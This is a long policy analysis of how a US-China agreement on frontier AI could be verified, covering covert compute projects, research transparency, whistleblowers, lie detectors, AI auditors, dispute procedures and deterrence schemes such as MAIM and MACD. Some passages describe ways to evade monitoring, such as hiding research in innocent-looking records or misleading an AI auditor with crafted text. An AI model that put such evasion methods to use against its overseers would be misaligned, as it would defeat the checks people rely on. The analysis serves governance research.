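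### Military and intelligence sites

Whether inspectors could enter classified data centres is an open question for both countries. Baker and colleagues include limits on military AI among the rules verifiers might check. Cankaya mentions military exemptions only in passing, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave sovereignty out of their analysis.

A general exemption could undo most of the agreement. If the United States could exempt 1 percent of its chips in 2029, it could keep 1.44 million H100e away from inspectors, almost as many as Plan A's median estimate for a hidden Chinese project. Under the earlier assumptions about research speed, a team with that many chips and one year of work left in 2030 would finish in about 2037, before the declared sites. China's 1 percent would be only 200,000 H100e, and its team would need about 36 years. Neither government would have to hide its building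 or smuggle chips, and a rival that found the site would not have found a violation.

Amazon's planned data centres for the US government, which are partly classified, could take up much of the American 1 percent. No comparable public estimate exists for China.

A narrower exemption might be tolerable. Each country could keep the same small number of chips in classified sites, with inspectors counting them before they went in. A limit of 50,000 H100e would allow a good deal of ordinary military work but would be only a tenth the size of the hidden project in Plan A's scenario. The governments could also cap the connections between those chips, since inspectors can check a cap without reading any code. They would still need a way to confirm later that nobody had removed the caps or added chips, and either military might refuse to let a rival's technicians back in.

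IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In that dialogue, the two governments could discuss the number of exempt chips without revealing what any classified site does.

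## Opening research and protecting people who report

Two teams of government auditors can examine only a small part of a large AI laboratory's work, and they can enter only the sites on their list. Plan A would publish the research done at frontier training sites so that anyone could help the auditors check it. Research at a hidden site would stay unpublished, but the site would need staff, and some of them might report it.

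### What Plan A would publish

Plan A proposes a policy of "total research transparency" for the declared sites where companies train models and run experiments. Each site would keep two sets of records. The first would hold the model weights, the numbers a model computes as it runs, and some training data and settings. Nobody, including the company's own researchers, could look at these directly. The second would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems. Anyone could request an item from the second set, and every item that left the site would also go into a free public database. Outsiders could rent chips at the site and run experiments on half-trained models, as the company's staff do.

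To protect the weights, Plan A would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and auction the capacity. According to *Introducing Plan A*, smuggling a model out over the network would take decades, but that is true only if the thief can use very little of the connection. A two-terabyte model would take 23 days at full speed and about 63 years if the thief could hide data in only a thousandth of the traffic. A description of a new training method is small enough to send in a fraction of a second, and Plan A would allow this.

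A government that wanted to run a forbidden experiment at a declared site would have to disguise it from every university, rival company and hobbyist who might study the records, without knowing what they would look for. That would probably be harder than fooling a few overworked auditors. But the plan concedes in a footnote that a cheater might hide research inside innocent-looking records. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement noticed the footnote and thought that someone could measure how much research could be hidden this way, but that nobody was trying.

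Publication should also make private discoveries less rewarding, because companies now compete partly through methods their rivals lack. Plan A gives the example of "neuralese", AI reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning, but each company has a motive to study neuralese in case a rival does. If each company had to share any success and could see that no rival was working on neuralese, that motive would mostly disappear.

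The argument may underrate researchers' other motives. On Reserve's *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast about AI and investing, host Nevin Freeman argued that engineers want the world to know what they have worked out. He thought DeepMind and the early OpenAI published so much because they could not have attracted researchers otherwise. Publication might therefore speed up research. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, largely agreed and said that the "load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation, which he added would be extremely hard to do well.

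A LessWrong commenter imagined how publication could spread a method before regulators had time to judge it. An Indian company publishes a paper about some new training data, and academics notice that its model has become subtly smarter. The paper is too vague for anyone to reconstruct the method. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, other companies have probably copied the technique.

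### Published methods reach hidden teams

A covert project can read whatever a declared site publishes. Plan A compares total transparency with three alternatives and gives what it calls very rough guesses about how much would leak. It disclaims expertise in security and welcomes forecasts from people who have it.

| Option | Who sees the research | Share of new methods that leaks | New models allowed |
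|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at the site; the public may read edited reports | 47% | Yes |
| Algorithmic security | Only people who live at the site and cannot send information out | 14% | Yes |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | Not applicable | No |

If methods became 243 times as efficient over ten years, as in the earlier example, a hidden team's 500,000 H100e would be worth about 20 million under total transparency and 1.1 million under algorithmic security. Filtering gives much less protection than confinement because researchers can memorise a method and leave with it. Few researchers would agree to live in a sealed data centre for years, so the 14 percent option may not be practical.

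Plan A's answer is to favor progress through added compute, which a spy cannot copy, so that there are fewer new methods to leak. A reader objected that companies would do less research if competitors got the results free. The AI Futures Project replied that this was an advantage, because it wants less research into methods.

Plan A favors total transparency because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than covert projects. Today, officials who want to understand a new system must rely on employees of the company they are regulating, whereas under Plan A any scientist could check the company's case that the system is safe. This argument is strong if hidden teams are small, but weaker for an American project with 2.2 million hidden H100e, because published methods would increase what a much larger stock of compute could achieve. Plan A does not appear to weigh transparency against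 a covert project of that size.

The policy would also be hard to reverse. If the governments found after five years that hidden teams were gaining too much, stopping publication would not recall what they had already published. Another commenter warned that new techniques might make existing open-weight models dangerous, and thousands of people already have copies of those models.

### Keeping methods secret

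The commenter who wanted to restrict publication proposed nearly the opposite of Plan A. Researchers would need a security clearance, and telling outsiders about advanced methods would be a serious crime, as it is for nuclear weapons designs. The commenter argued that most progress in AI has come from people sharing their discoveries freely, so secrecy would slow the field.

Officials from each country would still work in the other's laboratories, so both governments could use a powerful method in secret. This is the objection described earlier. The commenter accepted it but still wanted the restrictions because they would delay the discovery. The commenter put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent if the discovery was made anyway. Restricting publication is therefore mainly a way to gain time. It would keep powerful methods from terrorists and smaller states, but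 not from the two governments most able to run a large covert project.

Kokotajlo's group saw some benefits in restrictions, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The group said it was open to restrictions if governments had the will and someone found a way to limit the harm.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, supports openness after trying to assess companies without it. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes METR's months-long study of the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Every question needed an obvious link to that risk, so METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training. Companies could also black out their answers, and for months only a few METR staff could discuss them. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints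 by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

According to Cotra, total transparency would make it almost trivial to check whether companies were following a rule, but it is "a very tall order" because the companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Cotra expects that outside auditors will most likely have to check compliance instead.

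Auditors who depend on a company's permission would be a poor defence against a covert project. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on Plan A, said on Reserve's podcast that when access is voluntary, companies can press evaluators for favourable reports. He wants government staff and outside assessors to have full access by right and to publish what they find. Even then, a company secretly supplying an agency with model weights could say the work was classified and keep the assessors out.

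### The people on a secret project

As calculated earlier, Plan A's hidden Chinese project must face about a 15 percent chance of discovery each year. If only insiders' reports could reveal it and the team had 300 members, each member's chance of reporting it in a given year would have to be about 1 in 1,800. For the American project that needs 5.7 years, the chance would have to be about 1 in 740 with a team of the same size, or 1 in 74 if AI systems did most of the work and the team had only 30 members. Automation thus reduces the number of potential witnesses as well as labour costs, and careful vetting would make each remaining member less likely to report.

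Inspectors could also track where experts work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Silence is weaker evidence in AI today, because researchers at American companies publish little anyway. Total transparency would strengthen it, since everyone at a declared site would have a public record of experiments. But researchers would also disappear from that record when they retired, changed fields or fell ill. If 100 of a country's 5,000 leading researchers disappeared from it in a normal year, a covert project that recruited 10 a year would be hard to notice.

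Interviews can help explain such absences if people feel free to speak. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to question scientists in private, even outside the country. Many scientists refused unless an Iraqi official or a tape recorder was present, and the inspectors held only a few private interviews. Some governments took the refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq turned out to have none. Frightened scientists may refuse private interviews whether or not their government is hiding something.

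If the two sides exchanged staff, each would have people who know the other's researchers and would notice if several disappeared. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. They watched the gates but did not join the design teams. An exchange researcher at an AI laboratory would learn its methods as well as its researchers' names, so the exchange would add considerable risk unless the laboratory published its methods.

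Spies would probably remain important under any of these arrangements. *Espionage in Our AI Future* warns that AI may make electronic communications less secure. If so, an insider who is willing to talk might have no safe way to do it.

### What the law allows

A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects certain staff of frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Kokotajlo had argued for such rules after leaving OpenAI. On The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, he and Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, discussed four requirements they had proposed for frontier developers. The two disagree about much of AI policy, so protection for company whistleblowers may have fairly broad support.

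For classified work, a 1998 law lets an intelligence employee or contractor take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. The procedure can stall, as it did in 2019 when the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, even though the inspector general had found it credible. Trump dismissed that inspector general in April 2020.

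The procedure also covers only some concerns, including violations of law and false statements to Congress. If the United States and China signed a political declaration with no legal force, an employee who discovered a breach might have nothing unlawful to report.

That employee almost certainly could not lawfully tell anyone outside the government if the information was classified. The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Reality Winner, a contractor who sent a news site one classified report on Russian election interference, was sentenced to five years and three months in prison in 2018. Telling a Chinese inspector would be even more dangerous, because passing defence secrets to a foreign government can carry a life sentence or, in some cases, the death penalty.

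A member of Congress could make the information public with less legal risk. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing. An employee could lawfully inform the intelligence committees, and a member might then make the information public. The member could still lose their seat on the committee, and perhaps in Congress.

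Chinese insiders face greater risks and have fewer places to go. Supplying state secrets to foreigners can carry the death penalty, and in 2016 state television reported a death sentence for Huang Yu, a computer technician who had sold classified documents. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. People in secret posts need permission to travel abroad, which makes it harder to defect as Pasechnik did. Even warning colleagues can be risky. In January 2020, police reprimanded the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang for writing to colleagues about a new virus.

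An American who talks to a newspaper about a secret project also informs China, while a Chinese insider would usually have to contact a foreign intelligence service to inform the United States. The United States could then find it hard to prove a breach without exposing the source.

An agreement could narrow the gap by requiring both countries to make it legal to report a hidden site to a joint inspection body. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, proposed something similar for nuclear disarmament and called it societal verification. For AI, the law would have to protect reports about a site's location and purpose without allowing people to hand over weapons designs or model weights. A Chinese law of this kind might reassure nobody at first, because insiders would wait to see what happened to the first person who used it. They would probably find an offer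 of asylum for their whole family more reassuring.

### What legislators would know

Someone in Congress would probably know about a secret American project. By law, the president must keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. The Pentagon reports its most secret programmes, called special access programmes, to the defence committees each year. For the most sensitive of these, the defence secretary can skip the written report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

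A legislator who knows about a secret programme still has little power to stop it. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration told a few congressional leaders that it was wiretapping Americans' international calls without warrants. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he could not judge the programme because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, about four years after it began. A secret AI project could finish most of its work in that time, and the legislators who heard about it would need technical advice even more.

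New laws on frontier AI might not help much. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared the three main proposals in Congress, none of which had passed. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. As Transformer describes them, the bills deal mainly with companies. A Commerce official probably could not inspect a Pentagon or CIA project without a clause explicitly allowing it.

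The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but a covert project has no reason to release one. Larsen argued on Reserve's podcast that rules should apply once a company starts using a model internally. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators might notice if a company gave its weights to an agency, but they would work for the same government and could be ordered to keep quiet.

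To cover government projects, Congress could require the president to certify every year that no agency was running undeclared frontier training, and could give cleared technical staff the right to check. Lying in the certificate would be an urgent concern that an employee could report. The certificate would also give China limited assurance, since Beijing would have to trust American legislators to check.

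China has no comparable body outside the leadership's control. The National People's Congress meets in full for a week or two a year and does not investigate the army against the Party's wishes. The Party's discipline inspectors are more powerful. They take anonymous complaints, and since 2023 a purge has reached two former defence ministers and commanders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles, so investigators can evidently get inside very secret organisations. But they report to Xi and the top leadership, so they might expose an AI project that a general or a company had hidden from Beijing but would not expose one that Beijing had ordered.

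### Lie detectors and AI auditors

Plan A expects lie detectors and AI auditors to settle most of these doubts by 2040. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong page, one of its authors put the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three if AI had paused at the level of top human experts, and about 95 percent with superintelligence. The author added that the case for Plan A does not depend on them. That may be right about the deal as a whole, but the confidence about 2040 depends partly on the lie detectors.

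Today's lie detectors are far from good enough. The polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure, so a nervous but honest person can fail it. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. It estimated that a test strict enough to catch eight spies would also fail about 1,600 honest people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

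Companies are selling alternatives to the polygraph. The Intercept (2023) reported that one of them, Converus, was lobbying for rules that would let the US government use such alternatives. Converus advertised that its test was used in American police recruitment and by Latin American companies, but this does not show that the test works well. Detecting intentions from a distance is even harder. Aftergood (2021) reports that the JASON panel of scientists told the Pentagon in 2008 that a technical solution was far off, and that cultural differences might be insurmountable without years of training. The finding is old, but a test for both Americans and Chinese would still have to deal with those differences.

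A much more accurate lie detector would help a lot. Suppose it were right 99 percent of the time and inspectors tested 10,000 researchers, 100 of whom worked on a secret project. It would correctly flag 99 of them and wrongly flag 99 other researchers. A second, independent test of everyone flagged would leave about 98 of the secret project's researchers and one other person. But each government would have to let a rival's inspectors question its scientists, and perhaps its leaders, with a machine that both sides trusted. Questioning a president also wouldn't reveal a project that staff had kept secret from the president.

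Managers of a covert project could also use lie detectors to protect it, by asking every member each month whether they had spoken to an outsider or were thinking about it. Unless an agreement kept the technology out of secret programmes, which would be nearly impossible to check, managers might use it to find and remove whistleblowers before it could help expose the project.

An AI auditor would read everything at a site and report only whether it had found a violation. The inspectors could then erase it so that no secrets left the site. This might allow checks on classified data centres that neither army would open to foreign people. The nearest designs today, such as Cankaya's isolated computers, only rerun samples of declared work. An auditor that exercised judgement would need protection from hidden loyalties and from text written to mislead it. Total transparency would help with hidden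 loyalties, because both countries could study how the auditor was trained. Protecting it from misleading text remains difficult, because the operator of a secret site would have plenty of time to practise on similar models.

### Who else could use the monitoring

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that these tools would give governments extraordinary power over their own citizens. Plan A would route nearly all AI use through monitored data centres, where officials would be physically able to read it. By the 2030s, that would include people's use of AI to run businesses, plan election campaigns and discuss their private lives.

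Plan A's privacy rules would let some services delete every conversation, but only if they used AI systems behind the frontier. According to the essay, the plan would reserve 100,000 H100e worldwide for these services, about one-millionth of the 100 billion for uses that leave records. The essay also criticizes the plan for having elaborate mechanisms to stop either country from leaving the deal but almost nothing to make them keep the privacy rules.

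A Plan A author at the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse in a race, where fewer companies and countries would control the best AI and the public would see less of how they trained it. They added that Plan A could still work with a much larger private share and without its ban on new open-weight models. The author accepted that the two governments might later drop the privacy rules, but said other plans had the same weakness.

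The concession about the private share is useful because it suggests that much of the surveillance isn't necessary for verification. The rest of the reply compares Plan A with alternatives and leaves open how anyone would enforce privacy against a government that already had access to the data.

Weak privacy would also make covert projects harder to find. An engineer who suspected a classified programme of breaking the agreement might well ask an AI system what the law allowed, whom to contact and how to stay safe. If the government running the programme could read that conversation, it would learn about the report before anyone else.

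## What happens when one side suspects the other

The first sign of a covert project might be a message from an insider, or a gap between the chips a country bought and those it declared. Neither would prove a breach, so the suspicious government would have to decide how much to believe and what to demand, and the accused government how much to reveal.

### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has a covert project. The government's monitoring raises an alarm 70 percent of the time if a project exists, and 5 percent of the time if none does. In 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a real project and 70 of those would set off the alarm, while the other 900 would produce 45 false alarms. Since 70 of the 115 alarms are genuine, an alarm raises the chance of a covert project to about 61 percent.

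A government that started at 2 percent would reach only about 22 percent, because 49 of its 63 alarms would be false. If p is the starting estimate, d the chance of detecting a real project and f the chance of a false alarm, the estimate after an alarm is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

The next table adds a second piece of evidence. It assumes a guilty government would refuse an inspection 90 percent of the time, while an honest one would refuse 30 percent of the time to protect military secrets. It also assumes inspectors would find a real project 80 percent of the time and never report one that did not exist.

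| Evidence | Estimate of a government that started at 10% | Estimate of a government that started at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 61% | 22% |
| An alarm, then a refused inspection | 82% | 46% |
| An alarm, then an inspection that finds nothing | 24% | 5% |
| Two independent alarms | 96% | 80% |

Even after a clean inspection, the more suspicious government puts the chance of a secret project at 24 percent, which is higher than the trusting government's estimate after the alarm. This difference would matter when an accuser needed allies. If the United States suspected China and wanted South Korea to stop selling China memory chips, South Korean officials could look at the same satellite image and reasonably think it was probably a false alarm.

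The right response also depends on the harm of being wrong. Suppose that ignoring a real project would do a government 20 units of harm, and that each response would stop a real project. If the suspicion is wrong, demanding an inspection does 1 unit of harm, imposing sanctions does 10 and destroying data centres does 100. The government should then demand an inspection if the probability that the project is real is above about 5 percent, impose sanctions above 33 percent and destroy data centres only above 83 percent. After one alarm, the trusting government would ask for an inspection and the suspicious one would want sanctions. These harm figures are invented, but a workable agreement needs a response that does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so that governments can use it at 22 percent.

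False accusations would also be common. If two honest countries each have a 5 percent chance of setting off a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 64 percent.

### China accused

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives the most detailed procedure. Much of the procedure comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

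Suppose American satellites photograph a large array of cooling towers beside a small building in Guizhou, and an informant says the building contains AI chips. The United States notifies China, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain the building within five days, compared with ten under the chemical convention. China replies that a provincial cloud company owns the building and had not finished its paperwork.

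American officials could share the photograph, but sharing what the informant said might get the informant killed. The draft promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, but it also requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Those two rules seem to conflict, and a cautious informant would assume that China would see the report. So the United States would probably present a weaker case than it had.

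It could then request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. If the Executive Council approved, China would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search anyone who left. A day is long enough to wipe the chips, but it would be hard to get thousands of them past the search. Even wiped chips would show a breach, because the draft bans any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

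China could block an inspection requested by the United States, because the AI draft's Executive Council approves inspections by consensus and the two countries are initially its only members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Even so, no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The AI draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If satellite images and electricity records still left 100 buildings in one country under suspicion, inspectors would need five years to visit them all.

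If the council found China in violation, it could order more monitoring, require China to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". But that finding needs consensus too, so China would have to agree to it. The United States could still restrict trade or travel on its own. It could also appeal to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

As a last resort, the draft lets any party with credible evidence of a serious breach use cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes against AI hardware without a vote, provided that they are necessary and proportionate. That party must publicly state what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues include this openly because they think deterrence is central to the treaty and clear rules would limit abuse. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise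 after a foreign strike on its territory. The council would review the strike afterwards, again by consensus, so the attacker could block any criticism.

China could also leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. It would first have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still be attacked if it then worked on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. If accused, China might find it easier to stay and refuse inspections.

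### The United States accused

Now suppose Chinese intelligence hears that an American agency is secretly using part of a cloud company's data centre in Virginia. The deadlines are the same, but the evidence is different. The building is well known and the chips are where the sales records put them, so Beijing needs to find out who is using them.

That makes chip counts and satellite images less informative. If they would reveal such a project only 30 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for American monitoring, and both had the same rate of false alarms, an alarm would raise China's estimate from 10 percent to 40 percent rather than 61 percent. Without an alarm, China's estimate would fall only to about 8 percent, while Washington's would fall to about 3 percent.

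The United States might reply that the work is classified. The draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites, and American law has a precedent for refusing access entirely. The 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection might threaten national security. If Congress attached the same condition to an AI treaty, a president could lawfully keep inspectors out of the sites that worried China most.

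If China suspected the United States of cheating, it would have fewer ways to punish it than the United States would have in the reverse case. Washington can press its allies to cut off chips and chipmaking machines, but Beijing has no similar hold over American chip supplies. It could restrict exports of rare earths, as it did in 2025, at some cost to its own producers. It might do better to publish its evidence and hope that Congress or American reporters investigated. If that failed, it could only leave the agreement, start its own secret project or attack. A procedure with the same rules for both sides would therefore push China towards breaking the agreement sooner than it would push the United States.

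Inspections that the suspected country cannot veto would help both sides. New START, the last US-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, gave each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases. An AI agreement could give each country a similar quota for undeclared sites. A government that saw a 22 percent chance of a secret project could then check without making a formal accusation or getting its rival's consent.

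### Plan A's answer to disputes

Plan A has no comparable procedure. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor and destroy compute, but includes almost no detail on how they would settle a disagreement before that point. In the scenario's dispute over a Chinese company's research, the American president calls Xi, and they "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

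The essay argues that agreements exist to replace such contests of strength, and gives the World Trade Organization's dispute system as an example. It suggests that the gap in Plan A is likely deliberate, because any tiebreaker acceptable to one country would probably be unacceptable to the other.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better proposal. The author added that publishing research and threatening compute would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. The essay's writer answered that leaders would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing the rules, since that risk is more concrete than the diffuse and uncertain risk from AI.

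The reply is fair if the alternative is no agreement, but it doesn't answer the point about adoption. A written procedure also may not survive a quarrel between the strongest members of an agreement. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

### MAIM and MACD

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence by sabotage, known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which needs no agreement. Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity, starting with cyberattacks on training runs and paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. More extreme attacks include killing leading researchers, firing missiles at data centres and setting off nuclear weapons high above a country to wreck its electronics.

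Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney puts the chance that it would attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months at 60 percent, and the chance that Washington would then back down also at 60 percent. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that all of this would happen. Delaney says the same logic could apply if the countries were swapped.

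Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) is part of Plan A, and the two countries would have to build it together. As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would stop working without regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. Each country would also keep roughly its pre-agreement stock of compute in "cold storage", which the rival could not threaten in this way.

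*Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* calls MACD a version of MAIM, but the two differ in ways that matter for a hidden site:

| | MAIM | MACD |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it possible | Each state's own spies, hackers and weapons | Data centres and chips that both states agree to leave vulnerable |
| What a rival can damage | Any AI project that it can find and reach | Newer declared compute, chip factories and robots |
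| What triggers it | A bid for dominance, as the rival judges it | A breach or the collapse of the agreement |
| Effect on a covert site | None until the rival finds it | None directly, even after the rival finds it |

Neither threat can stop a project that nobody has found. MAIM could at least be used against the site once its location was known. MACD would punish the cheating country by destroying its declared data centres, but the secret chips would keep running because they would need no "continue" messages.

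Carrying out the threat could even help the secret team, because engineers would need time to install and power the chips in cold storage. Until they did, the hidden site might be one of the largest working AI projects in the world. If the stocks matched Plan A's 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, Forethought's split would give the United States 160 million and China 16 million, both far more than a hidden Chinese project with 1.5 million.

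The threat is also less believable when China makes it. In Plan A, China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. According to Tom Davidson's Forethought essay, destroying the newer compute would reduce that to a tenth. A Chinese leader who caught the Americans cheating would have to accept that loss to punish them.

Davidson doubts that either country would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks first expects retaliation. Under MACD, the same fear would discourage a government from destroying a cheating country's data centres, since it would then lose its own, along with factories and robots that by then make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres without human approval, which would make the threat more believable but mistakes much worse. With the figures used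 earlier, a system that acted on one alarm would be wrong 39 percent of the time if the prior chance of cheating was 10 percent, and 78 percent of the time if it was 2 percent.

### No clear signal

In the discussion below the essay on Plan A's dispute procedures, its writer points out that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear sign of attack. Radar stations can detect missiles, and each side knows that the other can detect them. The writer compares the sign of a dangerous AI project to a panel of experts who disagree about whether someone has launched a missile.

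Like a missile warning, a suspicion about a secret AI project can be wrong, but it might last for years. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported several incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. In that case, ground radar could show within minutes that no missiles were coming.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), describes how one government could overestimate or underestimate the other's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a new method that needed few chips, just as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American officials in January 2025. If each government fears that the other will misread the situation and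 strike, each has a reason to strike first. Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to look weaker than it is, and that a spy checking a rival's progress looks much like one stealing its methods.

Delaney reports two replies to the complaint that AI has no clear red lines. The first is that ambiguity can still deter. For example, Russia doesn't know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would lead a member to shoot down an aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. The second is that a state can show its limits by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate.

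Both responses work best when the target knows that its rival can see the project. A government with a secret site may not expect an attack, and a minor cyberattack would reveal that someone had found the site. The government could then move the model weights before a more serious attack.

### How quickly a collapse could become a race

Agreements can also fail because of disputes unrelated to cheating. *Introducing Plan A* notes that New START, which was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, broke down over the war in Ukraine. The AI Futures Project wants more research on how often agreements decay and how closely Plan A resembles earlier ones.

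Davidson argues that Plan A would make such a collapse unusually dangerous. The plan holds back better methods while countries build far more chips, so an intelligence explosion after a collapse could run much faster. On the plan's figures, the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and 10,000 times as much in 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

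The last figure is doubtful because it comes from applying one rough estimate four times in a row, and some experiments take time however many chips are available. But even in the two-week version, the draft treaty's five days for an explanation and one for access would use up almost half the time. In 2040, the race could be over before the first acknowledgement was due.

A hidden project would matter more for what it had learned than for its chips. Under Plan A, companies publish new methods and governments decide which ones to ban. A secret team with a few hundred thousand chips could spend years testing the banned methods on a small scale. If the agreement collapsed, its government could apply the best of them the same day to billions of chips in its declared data centres, while its rival was still deciding which to try.

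Extra compute also makes it more tempting to cheat openly. Davidson worries that one project could start an intelligence explosion in a declared data centre, copy the results elsewhere and finish before anyone destroyed the chips.

### Limiting total compute

The obvious remedy is to have fewer chips. The draft treaty lets its council limit yearly chip production to replacements and modest growth, so that no country can stockpile chips and then break out quickly. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips, which might delay a breakout by a decade or more, but decided that the benefits of using them were too great to give up.

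Davidson proposes stopping the growth of compute and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. This would make a collapse less sudden, and governments could still add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres they had already built. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the problem and says a version of Plan A that limited total compute might be easier to enforce. Neither is sure which approach is safer. Progress through more compute would probably allow systems whose reasoning people can read, and Davidson considers losing that advantage a serious drawback.

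A limit on compute would also make covert projects more important. If the world stayed at 200 million H100e, a hidden stock of 1.5 million would remain 0.75 percent of the total instead of shrinking to a negligible share. Better methods would also leak to the secret team. Davidson would respond partly as Plan A does, by steering research towards methods that a small team could not easily use.

The two governments would also have to agree on how many chips each could keep. If they froze the pre-agreement shares that Forethought gives, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China, and Beijing would probably refuse. Under equal limits, the United States would have to give up most of its chips or wait while China caught up. It would also have the larger stock from which to hide a few.
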